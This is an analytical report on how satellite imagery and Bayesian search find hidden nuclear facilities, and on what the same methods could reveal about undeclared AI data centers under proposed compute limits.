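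According to Cook, the IAEA says Iran has announced since 2020 that it intends to do nuclear-related work at the site. Iran says no such work is going on there now. The two statements are compatible, but the IAEA cannot check whether work is going on without entering the tunnels. In September 2026 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images were not enough to determine what was happening in the mountain and that the IAEA should verify it on the ground. He was right about the images, but according to NDTV his government never arranged the visit.

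The Institute could measure the Natanz halls before workers covered them, but nobody outside Iran has seen the halls inside Pickaxe Mountain from above. Analysts can estimate how much rock Iran has dug out from the size of the waste heaps, but the CSIS study found that Iran had been flattening and removing them.

Analysts are now asking the same questions about another site. In November 2026 the Institute described new tunnels near Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan nuclear site. Images showed at least four active tunnel entrances, a perimeter wall and several checkpoints. The Institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair told Cook that the site could be a missile base, because its location and entrances resembled those of other missile bases in Iran, but that it was too early to tell.

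Even when Iran declares a site, inspectors need access to verify the declaration. In 2025 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but by November 2026 it had still not let inspectors see the plant. The only Iranian nuclear site they had been able to visit that fall was the Bushehr power plant (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). The IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

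## Finding a secret site without a lead

The NCRI's directions to Natanz cut the area an analyst had to search to about 1/27,500 of Iran. Iran has many large building sites and nearly all of them are innocent, so one that merely looks odd from above is probably innocent too. An informant's report of a secret plant at that location makes the site far more suspicious.

### How a lead changes the odds

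Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst examines a set of candidate sites and flags the ones that look like a secret plant. Let p be the share of candidates that really are secret plants. The detection rate, d, is the share of real plants that the analyst flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent sites that the analyst flags by mistake. Then:

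Probability that a flagged site is real = d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They assume a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| | One real site among 10,000 | One real site among five |
|---|---|---|
| Real sites flagged, on average | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Innocent sites flagged, on average | 100 | 0.04 |
| Chance that a flagged site is real | About 1% | About 96% |

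The analyst is equally skilled in both columns, and only the number of innocent candidates differs. With 10,000 candidates, the analyst would have to lower the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about four in a million to be 96 percent sure that a flagged site is the secret one.

Even a doubtful lead helps, though some turn out to be wrong, as when American inspectors found empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea in 1999. Suppose an informant says that one of five buildings is a secret plant, and there is only an even chance that the informant is right. A building that the analyst flags is still about 91 percent likely to be the plant. This is why the NCRI could be useful despite getting so many details wrong.

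A search without a lead still reduces 10,000 candidates to about 101, which the analyst could then examine again. If each further examination had the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the earlier ones, a site flagged twice would be about 47 percent likely to be real, and a site flagged three times about 99 percent likely.

In practice, mistakes in successive checks are usually related. A warehouse that looks like a centrifuge plant in one picture will probably look like one in the next, however sharp the picture is. Further checks help much only if they provide a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records or a visit.

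### Two conditions for a successful search

Broad-area search, or searching a large territory with no lead to a specific place, works when the target has a distinctive signature, meaning a visible feature that few innocent places share, and when the area is bounded, with few enough plausible places that someone can follow up every false alarm. In the formula, the signature determines the detection and false-alarm rates, and the boundary determines the share of candidates that are real.

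The more unusual a site looks, the larger the area an analyst can search for it. An analyst could search a whole continent for a space rocket launch pad, but could hope to pick out an ordinary-looking factory only from a short list of sites. A heavy water plant like the one in the 2001 image of Arak falls between the two.

### Why centrifuge plants are hard to recognize

Enrichment plants were once easy to detect because of their size and power use. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a description quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Diffusion plants also stand out in heat images. Arms Control Wonk (2015) published pictures from Landsat 8, an American government satellite, in which the two long halls of a Chinese diffusion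 plant were warmer than their surroundings.

The description of Oak Ridge comes from *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who has studied how to detect secret enrichment. Kemp contrasted Oak Ridge with a centrifuge plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built from the 1960s onward. The plant would make enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He put the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million. He argued that these properties make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect.

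Other estimates support this. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, considered a plant with 1,000 Pakistani P-2 centrifuges, which could produce 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent a year. It would occupy about 500 square meters and draw about 200 kilowatts. The two large halls at Natanz covered more than 100 times that area. Habib concluded that analysts would need other information to locate such a plant even roughly, and gave Natanz as an example.

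The heat from a centrifuge plant is no more helpful. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, a typical plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, much like a building where people prepare food, while a diffusion plant uses about 10,000. Habib's figures give 400 watts per square meter, still only one twenty-fifth of the diffusion figure. Wood and colleagues judged that infrared images could not detect a centrifuge plant, and that its buildings could look just like other industrial ones.

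Two other signals fade quickly with distance:

- **Leaked gas:** Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant are below atmospheric pressure, so a crack mostly lets air in rather than letting uranium hexafluoride out. Wood and colleagues thought that nobody could detect the tiny amounts that escape from more than a few kilometers away.
- **Magnetic fields:** The motors that spin the centrifuges produce a field that weakens with the cube of the distance. Habib estimated that a sensor could detect 1,000 unshielded motors from 1 to 2.1 kilometers away, depending on background noise. A centimeter of aluminum around each motor would cut this to 150 meters at most.

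Even with a detection range of 2.1 kilometers, covering Iran would take about 120,000 sensors. Both signals are therefore more useful for checking a suspected building than for finding one.

In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6* (Kemp, 2008), Kemp tried to get around this problem by proposing a search for the conversion plants that make uranium hexafluoride instead of the centrifuges that use it. When the gas escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles of uranyl fluoride, a compound found only around uranium processing. In MIT News' *Explained*, he later described a network of cheap, solar-powered sensors that would sample the air for these particles. Analysts would use weather records to trace a detection back toward its source, ideally to a few buildings, and inspectors could then ask to go inside.

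Such a network could find a secret site without an informant. But nobody had built one by 2016, which *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) attributed to high costs, limited detectors and simple countermeasures. Kemp expected governments would have to rely on other methods to verify nuclear agreements in the long term.

### The Missouri trial

Missile sites are much better targets for this kind of search. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) tested whether software could help people find them in satellite images. The University of Missouri team chose a search area of about 94,000 square kilometers of land on China's southeastern coast. Sites there typically have four to six launch pads in a ring around a central command or radar position, often with earth banks around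 each pad and a road linking them.

The team trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 94 images of missile sites elsewhere in China. For contrast, it added four images of land near each site. Because 94 examples are very few, the researchers flipped, rotated and shifted the pictures to produce almost 900,000 versions. They also started with a network that had already learned to recognize everyday objects in 1.2 million photographs.

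In tests on images held back from training, the network recognized 94.5 percent of missile sites and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the other images. These rates are close to those in the illustrative calculation. The researchers then ran the network on 19.7 million overlapping image tiles, each 256 meters across, and it flagged 9,278 of them. A second program grouped neighboring detections into 2,079 candidate sites, which together covered 0.15 percent of the land searched.

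The area contained 16 real sites, and 15 of them were among the candidates. Only about 0.7 percent of the candidates were real, even though the network was very accurate. The network had also flagged the 16th site with 99.999 percent confidence, but in only one tile, and the grouping program discarded isolated detections as probable errors.

The false-alarm rate was much lower in the search than in the tests, possibly because most of the coast is farmland, forest or housing that looks nothing like a missile site. At the test rate of 1.6 percent, the network would have wrongly flagged about 315,000 tiles. The lower rate is encouraging for broad-area search, but it also means error rates from a test may not apply in a new region.

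People then accepted or rejected each candidate on a screen. For comparison, three students with some experience of satellite images searched the same coast by eye.

| | By eye | With software, novices | With software, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time, adjusted to the same area | 57 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Real sites found by each person, of 16 | 12 to 15 | 11 to 15 | 15 |
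| Innocent sites reported by each person | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Counting only human labor, the novices were about 81 times faster than the students and about as accurate. The computer also needed about 23 hours for preparation and training, then about 13 hours to run the network on the images.

Both methods could discover sites that nobody had pointed out. An open-source list of missile sites included 14 of the 16. All three students found the other two, and the software flagged them too.

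The novices took an average of 1.2 seconds to judge each candidate, so the list was still useful even though more than 99 percent of it was wrong. At the same density of candidates, a search of all of Iran would produce about 39,000, which a novice could review in about 13 hours.

A search for centrifuge plants would not benefit in the same way, because nobody can recognize one in a second, and often not in an hour. Identifying one may require going inside. MIT News reported in 2018 that the IAEA had made at least 60 visits over three years to places outside Iran's declared nuclear program. At that rate, visiting 39,000 candidates would take almost 2,000 years. Even if sharper images eliminated 99 percent of them, visiting the rest would take about 20 years.

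Training would also be harder. Marcum and colleagues found that a network trained only on Chinese sites did better than one trained on more than 20 times as many sites from around the world, probably because the Chinese sites looked more alike. Only a few secret centrifuge plants are known, and they include halls in a desert pit, tunnels under a mountain and a building in an old fuel factory, so a program that learned to recognize all of them could still miss a new one.

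### China's missile silos

In the summer of 2021, independent analysts found that China was building three large fields of silos for long-range nuclear missiles in its north and west. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives the publication dates of these findings.

| Field | Made public | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 30 June 2021 | Decker Eveleth, with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
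| Hami | 26 July 2021 | Matt Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists |
| Hanggin Banner | 12 August 2021 | China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's university |

These are the best public examples of discovery from commercial images. No published account mentions an informant who named Yumen or Hami. But Lewis and Eveleth wrote in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that the discovery of about 120 silos at Yumen built on their earlier work mapping the units of China's missile force. According to Fillmore, Lewis credited Eveleth with "a clever search strategy" and said of the silos, "We thought they might be out there".

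The analysts also knew to look for the large domes that China put over the silos while workers dug them, because they had already seen such domes at Jilantai, a missile training area. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* shows identical domes at Jilantai, Yumen and Hami. The domes hid the holes from ordinary cameras, but they were easier for analysts to recognize than the holes would have been.

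The layout was just as distinctive, with the Hami silos forming an almost perfect grid, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. At the time, domes covered at least 14 positions, workers had cleared the soil at another 19, and the outline suggested about 110 in all. Newser's *Researchers See Signs of New Nuclear Missile Silos in China* (2021) gives the spacing as just under two miles. A grid of that size would cover nearly 1,000 square kilometers, well over a million times the floor area of Habib's centrifuge plant.

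Lewis told SpaceNews that radar images of the desert also showed man-made objects, which turned out on Google Earth to be wind turbines. He wondered why anyone would build them where so few people lived. Over a year of images, roads slowly spread between the silos. Turbines and roads in a desert have many innocent explanations, so they are weaker evidence on their own, but they support the case once someone has noticed the domes.

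China is nearly six times the size of Iran, but its missile planners have to be selective about where they dig. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* measured bedrock depth, slope, land cover and distance to a railroad at three existing fields. Analysts could use these measurements to rule out most of the country before searching for a fourth. Three examples are a weak basis for such a rule, though, and China could choose different terrain next time.

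The US government may have found the silos earlier. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg (2021), in *Commercial satellites — not US intelligence — revealed China’s missile program*, emphasize that private researchers made the fields public. But according to Newser, the Defense Department responded that it had been warning about this. As with American reconnaissance of Natanz, outsiders cannot tell when or why government analysts first noticed the construction. Even so, Eveleth and Korda showed that people without access to secret intelligence could find the silos.

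### North Korea's centrifuge hall

In November 2010 North Korea showed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, to Siegfried Hecker of Stanford University and his colleagues. Decision Sciences' *Monitoring nuclear weapons* describes the plant as hidden until that tour. There was general suspicion before the government invited the group to see it, but satellite images became informative only after analysts knew what was inside.

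Governments had suspected for years that North Korea was enriching uranium, and there were reports in 2002 that it had been in contact with the Khan network. But in 2008 Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged, despite reported traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents.

Yongbyon was also one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, so the search area was small, but the hall had no signature that would identify it in satellite images. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) explains that the complex's former fuel rod factory already had equipment for handling uranium and corrosive gases. North Korea could therefore adapt buildings there with only minor changes. 38 North later traced the plant's development in images from 2009 onward, just as the Institute traced the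 tunnels near Qom after their purpose became public.

Even with a lead, analysts can still disagree about whether a site is an enrichment plant, as they have over Kangson, a suspected second plant near Pyongyang. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) released information about the plant without knowing its exact location, because it wanted the public to hear about the doubts that government experts had been debating in private. Other analysts then identified a likely building. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) disputed the building's purpose, arguing that centrifuge plants have very few signatures visible from space.

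North Korea later published photographs taken inside its enrichment facilities, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities* still described Kangson only as an "alleged" enrichment plant. Analysts had years of images of a specific building and pictures of centrifuges, but could not be certain that the centrifuges were in that building.

### Syria's reactor

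A reactor should be easier to find than a centrifuge plant. In MIT News, Kemp explains that an operating reactor gives off a lot of heat, which infrared satellites can detect, and may leak radioactive xenon and krypton. But these signals appear only after the reactor starts. Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007, before Syria had started it.

American officials said in April 2008 that they had long had signs of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea, and that later reports pointed to the al-Kibar region. Analysts then searched images of the region and found a large building whose purpose they could not determine. Syria had added outer walls and a roof that hid its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building, reached the United States in 2007 and showed that it was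 a reactor.

Satellite images helped more here than they helped the public find Natanz, because the lead seems to have given only a region, while the Natanz lead gave a road and a village. Analysts had to find the building themselves, and they still needed someone with a camera to identify it, even though reactors are among the more recognizable nuclear facilities.

### Frequent coverage and machine learning

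Someone could object that the Natanz case is out of date. In 2002 a private analyst was lucky to find one suitable image in an archive. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, argue that satellite images are already so sharp that higher resolution would add little. They describe a "second revolution" in which satellites return to the same place often, sometimes several times a day, and many more people can use the pictures.

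The objection is right about sites like Natanz. Its halls lay in an open pit for several years, and a company that photographed the pit every day would have collected more than a thousand images, though clouds would have obscured some. At Hami, Korda's discovery became public less than five months after construction began. If a government dug a pit the size of Natanz's today, an outsider would be much more likely to notice it.

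Frequent images also help analysts monitor known sites. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* describes a Saudi missile base that an analyst writing for Jane's identified in 2013. Researchers at the James Martin Center knew about the base but checked it only every few years, when Google Earth added a sharp image. They later realized that free, blurry Landsat images had shown dramatic changes within months of the identification. Software could have alerted them to those changes, though it would have been monitoring a known site rather than finding a new one.

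Daily coverage of a whole country increases the number of false alarms, because every new picture can produce one. If a program checked 10,000 sites every day and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each time, it would raise about 36,500 false alarms a year. Many would concern the same few sites, which analysts could learn to ignore. But a program that looks for change would also keep flagging innocent new roads, warehouses and factories.

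*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that systems combining heat images with machine learning have shown "early promise", but that detection without human help remains difficult because governments deliberately disguise nuclear sites. It also states that heat-sensing satellites can reveal enrichment facilities. This is reasonable for diffusion plants, but it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that a centrifuge plant uses no more power per square meter than a kitchen.

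Allison and Herzog also consider how new technology could help a government hide. They score concealment and detection on abstract scales and subtract detection from concealment, so a positive result favors the government doing the hiding. They start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, which gives −30, because they think experts agree that detectors are currently ahead. In their model, concealment improves steadily with commercial AI, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. The scores are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog say the model is not meant to predict anything, so it cannot show which side will win, but it does show why progress in image analysis alone would not decide the outcome.

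More concrete evidence from 2026 shows that better coverage made large construction at Pickaxe Mountain and Behjatabad easier to notice and follow, but did not reveal what the tunnels were for.

Searching satellite images without a lead depends on a site's visible signature, which a government can partly control. *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* suggests that newer commercial images may help the IAEA find undeclared facilities, but warns that centrifuge plants' weak physical signatures limit remote sensing. A government that has studied the discovery of Natanz and the Chinese silos could avoid open pits, domes and regular grids. It could instead put a few thousand square meters of centrifuges in an existing factory, where daily images would show only ordinary truck traffic.

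Inspectors still depend heavily on leads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA looks for undeclared sites by combining its own limited information with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, then investigating the places they point to. Machine learning may help most with finding leads. Allison and Herzog note that intelligence agencies already use software to search trade, financial and shipping records for illicit purchases. Such software could give image analysts a company or a delivery address to start from. But if governments learn to 3D-print centrifuge parts instead of importing them, as Allison and Herzog fear, there will be fewer suspicious purchases to find.

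## What satellites can show of a hidden data center

AI data centers are easier to recognize from above than centrifuge plants, mainly because their operators have to remove so much heat. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the training of the most powerful AI models. Inspectors could enforce such a limit only if they knew about every data center large enough to break it, so they would have to look for undeclared sites, as the IAEA does.

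*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be to escape detection by outsiders. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. By their figures, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. That is 5,000 watts per square meter, about 30 times the power density of a typical centrifuge plant and half that of a gaseous diffusion plant.

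The size of data center that inspectors need to find depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, a developer would need 100,000 H100-equivalents to reach the highest limit in about five months, and 100 to reach the lowest. Any limit would have to fall over the years, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

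### The visible signs and how they fade

The main hall of a large data center usually has a flat, pale roof and could pass for a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how this nonprofit research group catalogs data centers, lists three features that together set a modern AI data center apart from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes how a data center's cooling and power equipment looks from above. Cooling towers stand in rectangular clusters, with round fan openings several feet across. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many smaller fans. Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, are narrow boxes without fans, lined up along the hall. In the United States, a substation is an open gray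 lot with transformers and steel frames, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

Analysts can identify most of this equipment at a resolution of 50 centimeters, slightly sharper than QuickBird's 61 centimeters in 2002. They generally need better than 30 centimeters to identify the small fans on a chiller.

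The cooling equipment changes most as a data center gets smaller. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten for the three smaller sizes. The top row scales up their power figure and uses the Federation's description of very large sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else similar cooling appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large clusters of cooling towers or long rows of chillers | Other very large data centers and some heavy industry |
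| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Satellites' ability to identify a data center drops most sharply between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, because cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. Below that, operators buy the same chillers as hospitals. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container with nothing on the outside to identify it.

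Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square meters would be an anomaly. They cite US government survey data showing that 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. But the United States has several million of these smaller buildings, and 3 percent of each million is 30,000. Many of their towers are small rooftop units that look different from the tall arrays on the ground at a data center, so the number of lookalikes must be lower, though the survey doesn't show by how much.

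Cooling is an imperfect sign for large data centers too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

The signs depend on heat, and the amount of computing behind a given amount of heat varies a lot. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers, or about 8,400 H100-equivalents per 10 MW. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 22,900 per 10 MW. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply only about 4,800 per 10 MW at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. If analysts cannot recognize sites below 10 MW, the computing they could miss at one site will grow as chips improve.

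### Recognizing a data center and finding one

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW but might fail below that. Their empirical evidence is a program for distinguishing data centers from other buildings, which Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a university cluster.

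These results do not show that the limit is exactly 10 MW. The sample had no data center between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might have recognized one of 5 MW. The limit could also be above 10 MW if the smallest site the program recognized was much larger. The 10 MW figure is based as much on engineering as on the test, since cooling towers become economical at about that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, and a perfect score means little without that number. If a program has a true detection rate of d, and its results at different sites are independent, its chance of recognizing all n sites is dⁿ. A program that recognizes only 74 percent of data centers would still get 10 out of 10 about one time in 20. It would need a detection rate of 97 percent to have the same chance of getting 100 out of 100.

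They also give no false-alarm rate. This gap is more serious for anyone planning a search, because the Missouri team's trial showed that even a very accurate program can produce a list of candidates that are almost all wrong.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. They recommend using satellites as a first filter, backed up by other evidence, which is a more cautious claim than "reliably detects".

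The Federation of American Scientists says that analysts may be unable to identify even much larger sites from scratch, because the buildings might be too generic. Its report covers hyperscale data centers, which it defines as those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 MW. Equipment varies between companies and countries. A substation beside a hall may serve a different customer, and the power plant that feeds the hall may be miles away. A completed data center also changes little from month to month, which gives analysts fewer changes to detect.

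This doubt comes from a trained image analyst's judgment, not from a failed search. Both of the report's case studies start with data centers whose locations were public, so they cannot show how often a search would succeed. The report also calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", although Clymer had already built his classifier.

Clymer tested whether data centers can be recognized in satellite images, while the Federation mainly doubts that a search could find them, so both could be right. The evidence that data centers above 10 MW can be recognized is encouraging but limited, and neither source provides evidence that a search would work. Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the Missouri trial with data centers, in a large region where they already know every site.

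In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rate using satellites to detect data center construction as highly feasible within a year. But they warn that images may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, and are unlikely to show whether a data center runs AI or something else.

The second warning matters because most data centers are not secret and many do not run AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which was probably too low even then. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. A perfect search would find all of these along with any secret ones. If an agreement required its members to declare their data centers, analysts could set aside the declared sites and concentrate on the rest.

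### How Epoch AI builds its catalog

Epoch AI has applied these methods on a larger scale than any other public project. Its researchers usually learn of a data center from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases. They then use satellite images, permits and company documents to confirm its location and estimate its size. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes this work, but few of the sites were hidden the way Natanz was, because someone had usually mentioned them in public.

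Amazon's data centers in Mississippi are a typical case. The *New York Times* alerted Epoch to them, and its researchers read that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in on buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They started with only a county and an owner, which was less precise than the road and village the NCRI had named, but they had a much better idea of what they were looking for.

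While examining a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for Meta's Prometheus data center, Epoch's researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. This shows that analysts can spot unfamiliar data centers in images. But they were already studying a small area that had attracted one data center, so the case is weak evidence of how well they could search a whole state.

When images don't reveal the location, the researchers search written records for an address. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators. The permit lists the number of generators and their capacity, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Not every government publishes such documents. Epoch's estimate for the Google site in Omaha draws on regulatory filings, while its estimate for the Huawei site relies on company disclosures.

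Next, the researchers count the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch told 404 Media that they focus on it because it is "a very useful clue" to power consumption. They estimate each unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans, then calculate the power available to the computers, known as IT power:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

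The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power equipment. One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate of their cooling capacity, based on these features, was 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by a standard industry formula.

Some estimates are less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. When Epoch compared the model with other evidence, such as known numbers of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the comparison was not an independent test. Epoch also once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers,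 and so estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about a data center's power use or the number and type of its chips. Epoch's model partly addresses the objection about power, but the objection about chips still stands because the roof hides them. Unless a company discloses its chips, Epoch infers their type from separate estimates of which chips each company owns.

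The catalog has grown quickly since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced it with 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the September 2026 figures.

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| November 2026 | 96 | 45% |

The latest estimate of the share, from 6 November 2026, has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The other 55 percent or so is not necessarily hidden. Epoch prioritizes the largest sites and, with some exceptions, includes only those that began operating in 2024 or later, so it has not cataloged many smaller or older data centers. Some are too obscure to appear in its sources.

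The catalog is also weak evidence about sites near the 10 MW limit. According to Epoch AI, the 96 data centers had a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts by November, or an average of about 157 MW each. Epoch warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. It has succeeded with sites ten times larger than the proposed limit, mostly in a country with public permits and an active press. This doesn't show that it could find a 10 MW site that no one had mentioned.

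### Checking company claims at Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images have been most useful for checking what companies say about known data centers. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman with 20 halls and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. The Federation compared the company's announcements with images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

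| Date | Khazna's claim | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units |
| 15 October 2024 | Construction had begun | An outline of the site and disturbed ground, the day before |
| 21 April 2025 | "Steel structures" were complete | Foundations still unfinished on 3 April |
| August 2025 | The site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 (made in October 2024) | Steel frame only nearing completion |

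Khazna made its claim about the steel 18 days after the April image, so that image alone would not disprove it. But images from 28 May and 10 June showed the foundations still being built, so the main frame could not have been complete in April. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April the company had also moved the completion date of its "initial project phase" to December 2026, which the Federation thought much more realistic.

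The image from May 2024 also supports the Federation's doubts about searching from scratch. Five months before Khazna announced the project, an analyst could have seen that someone was preparing to build at Ajman, but nothing in the Federation's description of the image points to a data center.

The dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, was about natural gas turbines that stood in the open. Elon Musk's company xAI had installed them to help power Colossus, its data center there with about 200,000 AI chips. The permit process covered 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025, aerial photographs from a flight commissioned specifically to check on them showed 35.

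The Federation calls the extra turbines a clear violation of the permits. After public complaints, xAI began to remove them, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. The evidence that started the public dispute came from a plane, but the Federation argues that analysts could also have made the original count from a satellite image. This is plausible, since its analyst could distinguish 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October 2025 by their exhaust stacks and air inlets.

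The permit gave observers in Memphis a number to compare with the photographs. Without it, the 35 turbines would have shown only that the site used a lot of power. This case was unusually easy to verify because everyone knew the building's location, owner and purpose, and the turbines were large and outdoors.

Estimating the site's total power was harder. The local utility had marked two substations on an image and given their capacities as 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later plans supported this. Epoch's count of the cooling equipment suggested a total of 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published 300 MW but is too wide to reveal a modest expansion.

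### Before the roof goes on

Images taken during construction can show a data center's internal layout, as they could at Natanz before Iran buried the halls. While the foundations are exposed, analysts may be able to see where the builders plan to install racks, the tall cabinets that hold the computers. The Federation suggests that analysts could estimate the number of rows and, from that, the site's capacity. It did not try this at Ajman, so nobody yet knows how accurate such an estimate would be.

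Natanz became harder to identify as work progressed, but a data center usually becomes easier. The Federation's sequence of construction stages runs from clearing the land through foundations, steel frame and roof to cooling, substations and commissioning. The most distinctive equipment arrives late, so an analyst may not recognize the building as a data center until the roof has hidden its layout. As at Natanz, archived images can help if a satellite took a sharp one while the foundations were exposed.

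Satellites have a fairly short time to observe a data center under construction. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the construction of a very large site at around two years, with a few thousand workers. Natanz was open to view for longer, but satellites now pass over far more often. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days, and Epoch uses them to track land clearing and new buildings.

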